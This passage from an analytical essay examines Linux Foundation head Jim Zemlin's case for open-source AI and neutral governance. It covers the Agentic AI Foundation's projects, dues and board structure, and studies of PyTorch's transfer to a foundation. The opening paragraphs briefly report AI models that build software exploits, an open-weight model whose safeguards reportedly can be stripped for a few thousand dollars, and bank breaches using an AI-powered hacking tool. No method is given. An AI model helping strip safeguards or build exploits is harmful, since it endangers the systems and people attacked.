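The risks have grown as models have become better at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of companies and open source maintainers early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, but withheld it from the public. In September an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu was comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. The House committees, whose account does not name the developer,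 added that anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.

The Zhipu model supports Zemlin's claim that restriction is "futile" if he meant that it cannot keep an ability secret for long. Zhipu released the model's weights despite already being on a US trade blacklist. But if he meant that restriction achieves nothing, he was wrong, because a five-month delay is enough time to fix a lot of software.

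Zemlin himself seems to accept this. His foundation joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos Preview in defence, and Zemlin (2026) welcomed it in *Introducing Project Glasswing*. He called the present "the most dangerous period", when attackers might gain a significant advantage, and wanted access to the best security tools "evenly distributed". He asked for maintainers to get the model free of charge, not for Anthropic to publish the weights. Anthropic donated $2.5 million to open source security work through the Linux Foundation, so he had an institutional reason to welcome the project.

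Glasswing does not strictly contradict what Zemlin said in 2023, because he was talking about calls to restrict open models, whereas Anthropic chose to hold back a closed one. But Glasswing is worth doing only if holding a model back gives defenders a head start, and that is also the best argument for delaying the release of dangerous weights.

A head start helps only if people install the fixes. Zemlin's 2026 slides included an estimate that attackers now exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before a patch comes out, compared with 63 days after disclosure in 2018. According to the House committees, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in autumn 2026, reportedly using an open source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

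Even so, the committees' first recommendation was to "Build the American Alternative". In September Congress had advanced a bill to promote American open source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Zemlin and the committees' Republican chairmen therefore agree that the United States needs better open models.

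Zemlin treated China's success as proof that open source works, while the chairmen saw a state strategy to make other countries dependent. The chairmen compared it to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove, and warned that models are harder to trace than equipment because people can adapt and rename them.

Dependence on Chinese models is a greater concern for future versions than for models that companies have already downloaded, which China cannot take back. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

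## Zemlin's argument for neutral governance

Zemlin argues that companies will invest more in shared AI tools if a neutral body owns them. His main recent example is the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a Linux Foundation body for tools and standards used by AI agents, systems that use other software to carry out tasks. He has made the case mostly in short statements at launches, so some of the steps below are reconstructed from what his colleagues and partners have said.

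A shared tool is more useful when everyone uses it. If every AI company had its own way of connecting models to databases, a database company would have to maintain a separate connection for each. In February 2026, Zemlin said that infrastructure for autonomous systems "must be open, interoperable and community-governed", according to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF, 2026), but he did not give this reasoning. Richard Seroter of Google Cloud came closer to giving it at the AAIF's launch, when he said that new technology needs shared standards to become widely used.

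Companies hesitate to build on a tool that a rival controls, because the rival could change it to suit its own products. Zemlin has implied this argument but not stated it outright. In June 2025, for example, he said that Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents work with one another, would gain "long-term neutrality" by joining the Linux Foundation.

A neutral owner should remove that fear, so that companies invest more. Matt White, who ran the PyTorch Foundation before Collier, said that putting projects under one foundation gives large technology companies enough confidence to start investing, according to The Stack's *There's growing pressure on the PyTorch Foundation*. Zemlin made a stronger claim at the AAIF's launch, saying that "only open governance" provides the transparency and stability these projects need to grow. The claim that companies will then settle on fewer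 competing tools comes from the AAIF's stated aims.

### The comparison with Kubernetes

The obvious precedent is Kubernetes, which Google created and in 2015 gave to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a Linux Foundation body. Google's rivals in cloud computing later built their own services on it. In his 2026 slides, Zemlin used Kubernetes as an example of an open alternative to closed cloud systems. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that the AAIF would be set up similarly to the CNCF.

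David Nalley of Amazon Web Services, who chairs the AAIF's board, wrote in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that the AAIF gained 97 members when it first opened to new ones, more than twice as many as the CNCF attracted in its first six months. That shows how much interest there is in agents, but a company can join a foundation without contributing any code. The CNCF's Kubernetes became the standard after Google gave it away, whereas the AAIF's best-known project was already a standard when it arrived.

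### What the Agentic AI Foundation hosts

The Linux Foundation launched the AAIF on 9 December 2025 with three projects, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to connect to external tools and data. A database company can write one MCP server, and any application that supports the protocol can use it.

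Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, contributed goose, a framework for building and running agents on the user's own machine. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for a text file containing instructions for AI coding agents on a particular software project, such as how to build and test it.

The Linux Foundation now holds the trademarks, and none of the three donors can set its project's direction alone. OpenAI probably gave up the least, since anyone could already write an AGENTS.md file. Anthropic gave up sole control of MCP, a protocol its main competitors use, although its engineer David Soria Parra was still the lead maintainer in October 2026. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is also a core maintainer.

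MCP is awkward evidence for Zemlin's argument because Anthropic's rivals built on it while Anthropic still owned it. In the year before the donation, people published more than 10,000 MCP servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all adopted the protocol. The open licence may have reassured these rivals enough, because they could have continued with their own copy if Anthropic had changed the protocol in ways they disliked. Neutral governance may still help keep them on the same version.

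Nalley cited MCP Apps as an early success. The extension, released in January 2026, lets tools show forms and dashboards inside a chat. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, and Nalley said MCP's move to neutral governance had made their collaboration possible. But OpenAI had adopted MCP well before the donation, and the extension came out only seven weeks after the donation, so he probably gave the move too much credit.

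The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had 305 members by 22 October 2026, up from 49 at launch. It also had ten projects. The latest four, announced in October, came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). A2A had moved to the foundation in August from the Linux Foundation's wider portfolio, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

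### Who pays and who decides at the AAIF

The table gives the dues that the Agentic AI Foundation charges companies already in the Linux Foundation. Others pay $5,000 to $20,000 more.

| Tier | Dues | Governing board | Technical Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limit of eight) | $350,000 | One seat each | One seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | A shared, elected seat | None |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None | None |
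| Associate (nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | Free | None | None |

The Agentic AI Foundation's eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the Platinum places are taken, so a newcomer cannot buy a guaranteed board seat. In July 2026 the foundation listed board representatives for every Platinum member except Block, and Zhong Wu of Shopify as the representative for the Gold members.

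Gold members have little power for what they pay. In February 2026, the 36 Gold members shared one board representative. At the listed price, their dues would come to $7.2 million, compared with $2.8 million from the Platinum members.

The Technical Committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. In July 2026, its chair was from Anthropic and its co-chair was from Microsoft, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Each project's maintainers and steering committee make the decisions about its code, the Linux Foundation told The Stack. Even so, paying companies have more technical influence here than at LF AI and Data, where graduated projects also vote on the technical council.

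### Why not LF AI and Data?

The Linux Foundation told The Stack that Block asked about a neutral home for goose after releasing it in January 2025, and that Anthropic wanted the same for MCP. The two companies decided that one foundation would be stronger than two, and OpenAI soon joined them. This account does not explain why they chose a new foundation for agents over the Linux Foundation's existing AI foundation, which already had a technical council.

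Control is a likely reason MCP's donors chose a new foundation. At LF AI and Data, MCP would have been one of dozens of projects, with no vote on the technical council until it graduated, and its donors would have shared the board with about a dozen established Premier members. In a new foundation, they could help write the rules and spend the whole budget on agents.

PyTorch had set a precedent in 2022 by getting its own foundation, which now also hosts vLLM, DeepSpeed and Ray, according to the PyTorch Foundation (2026). Separate foundations let each group concentrate on its own tools, but they also divide the governance of software that people use together. A Linux Foundation member that wants a guaranteed seat on the boards of both LF AI and Data and the AAIF has to pay $500,000, if a Platinum place comes free.

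### What changed when Meta gave up PyTorch

The best evidence on neutral governance comes from PyTorch. In September 2022, Meta announced that it was handing the project to a new foundation, whose first board would include AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia alongside Meta (*Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research*, 2022). The transfer changed who controlled PyTorch but not who could use it, since the project was already open source.

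In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) examined how contributors responded. They expected chip makers to respond the most, because a chip maker has to write code that connects its own hardware to PyTorch, and Meta could have made that work worthless by dropping support for the hardware. Economists call this a hold-up problem. App developers and cloud companies had less to fear because they depend only on PyTorch's general interface, which Meta was unlikely to change much.

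Yue and Nagle collected code changes that 4,138 people made between April 2020 and September 2023, and worked out who employed them from email addresses and online profiles. The percentages in the table, which follow from their regression results, are the chances that a contributor made at least one change in a given month. The middle column covers the months when Meta was privately recruiting other companies.

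| Contributors | Before April 2022 | April to September 2022 | From October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' employees | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| App developers' and cloud companies' employees | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Meta employees | 12% | 16% | 12% |
| People with no known company | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Chip makers' employees became about twice as likely to contribute, a statistically significant increase. It was especially clear at Google, Intel and Apple. Google counts as a chip maker here because almost all its changes supported its own AI chips. Nvidia, which had contributed for years, was the exception. Apple had no seat on the PyTorch board, which suggests that a company can respond to neutral control without having a vote.

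The other outside companies did not contribute significantly more or less. Meta's employees became more active during the transition, then less active, and some of its experienced maintainers left just before the announcement. Meta had made more than 70% of the changes in the period, so its loss of interest mattered. Yue and Nagle found only a very small net gain in participation. They pointed out that a company that gives up control also has less reason to keep investing.

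ChatGPT's release in late 2022 might have caused the chip makers' surge by increasing demand for AI hardware. To test this, Yue and Nagle looked at TensorFlow, Google's rival toolkit, where chip makers' contributions did not rise relative to those of other companies. That makes the AI boom an unlikely explanation. However, chip makers and other companies both became less active on TensorFlow, so some chip makers may have followed developers to the more popular toolkit.

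The study covers a single transfer, which some companies knew about in advance. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which helps fund his research lab, although Yue and Nagle said the foundation had no role in the design or analysis. Their results are too mixed to read like advocacy.

The findings support Zemlin's claim about fear of a rival's control, but only for companies that would lose a lot if the owner turned against them. Most companies using MCP look more like app developers than chip makers, since they depend on a shared interface. But MCP is young and still changing, so these companies may have more to fear from its owner than PyTorch's users did.

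### What donors hope to gain

In *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, Osborne (2024) studied 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation: PyTorch and 42 projects at LF AI and Data. He read the companies' proposals and announcements, surveyed maintainers of 16 projects, and interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees.

All the survey respondents said attracting new contributors was an important reason to donate. Wider adoption was important to 88%, open governance to 81% and influence over industry standards to 63%. A maintainer of Ludwig, a machine learning tool that began at Uber, said companies are reluctant to work on a project if a possible rival started it. This directly supports Zemlin's premise, though it comes from someone whose project was donated.

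The donors did not always get the help they wanted. A maintainer of Kedro, a data science tool, had rejected outside contributions because they were not good enough, and the Ludwig maintainer said that training newcomers takes time and money. Some companies had other reasons to donate. Kedro's clients, for example, worried about what would happen to the software if its team disappeared.

These answers show what donors hoped for, not what happened after they donated. The sample is also small and includes only people willing to discuss their company's decision. Osborne, who co-wrote the MOF paper, was a Linux Foundation contractor at the time, but a British research council funded the study.

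### Whether large companies keep control

A company that gives up ownership of a project can keep its influence through the people it employs. Osborne cited research by Zhang and colleagues, which found that about 10% of the companies made 80% of the code changes in OpenStack, a cloud project with its own foundation. A maintainer told Osborne in an interview that the donated projects he had seen were "still driven by the main inventors".

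PyTorch is an example. Meta kept the master copy of the code on its own systems, so only its employees could give changes final approval. According to Yue and Nagle, this was still true in July 2024, almost two years after the transfer.

The Linux Foundation replied, in comments to The Stack about the AAIF, that "no single member can steer things unilaterally". That is a good answer to fears about Anthropic or OpenAI acting alone, but the eight Platinum members together hold every Technical Committee seat and nearly all the board seats.

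Some concentration is hard to avoid, because the people who do most of the work usually know the most about it. Yue and Nagle's results also suggest that a project can lose some of that work if its main contributor loses control. A fairer test is whether outsiders can become maintainers. MCP partly passes, since an OpenAI employee helps maintain the protocol, which Anthropic created.

### Who represents the public

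A body can be neutral between companies without being accountable to anyone else. Osborne drew on work by Seger and colleagues, who separated several meanings of "democratising AI", including making AI easier to use and sharing decisions about it with the people it affects. Donating software to a foundation shares decisions among companies, which is a much narrower change.

AAIF members' rights depend on their membership level. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, joined in October 2026 as an Associate, so it has no vote. The Gates Foundation joined as a Gold member and can help elect a board representative. The Future of Life Institute, whose Isabella Hampton debated Zemlin in 2024, is a Silver member and can take part in working groups but has no board seat.

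Nalley's account contains a partial reply. Anyone can watch the Technical Committee's meetings, and members of every tier can join the working groups, which cover subjects such as security, privacy and regulation. This makes it easier for the public to see what the companies are doing, but no easier for it to stop them.

That may be acceptable for a file format. But the AAIF's executive director, Mazin Gilbert, said in October that its members were asking how to verify an agent's actions and who is accountable when an agent acts on someone's behalf. Those questions also concern customers, workers and courts. Governments can still pass laws that override a voluntary standard, but that becomes harder once thousands of products depend on it.

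### Neutral tools and closed models

Neutral governance of tools also doesn't change who owns the models. According to Osborne's summary, David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, along with Nick Srnicek, have argued that large AI companies use open source to shape industry standards and benefit from other people's work. The companies keep their advantages in chips, data, computing power and skilled staff.

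The companies' own statements are good evidence for this. Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's shareholders that PyTorch's popularity had been "very valuable for us", because Meta could easily use outside research built on it. The leaked Google memo that Zemlin wrote about in *We Have No Moat* advised the company to "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us".

None of the AAIF's ten projects is a model. Anthropic and OpenAI donated ways of connecting to models but kept their strongest models closed, and every useful MCP server makes those closed models more useful. Osborne noted in 2024 that companies had published models but had not transferred them to a neutral foundation, perhaps because nobody had worked out how to govern a model jointly.

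The best reply is that neutral tools make it easier to leave a closed model. Axios suggested that having A2A and MCP in the same foundation could help businesses choose providers by cost and performance. Open Responses, which OpenAI donated in October, has a similar purpose. It gives developers a common format for requests to models, so they can switch providers with few changes to their code. A business that uses it is less dependent on OpenAI, even though OpenAI's models remain closed.
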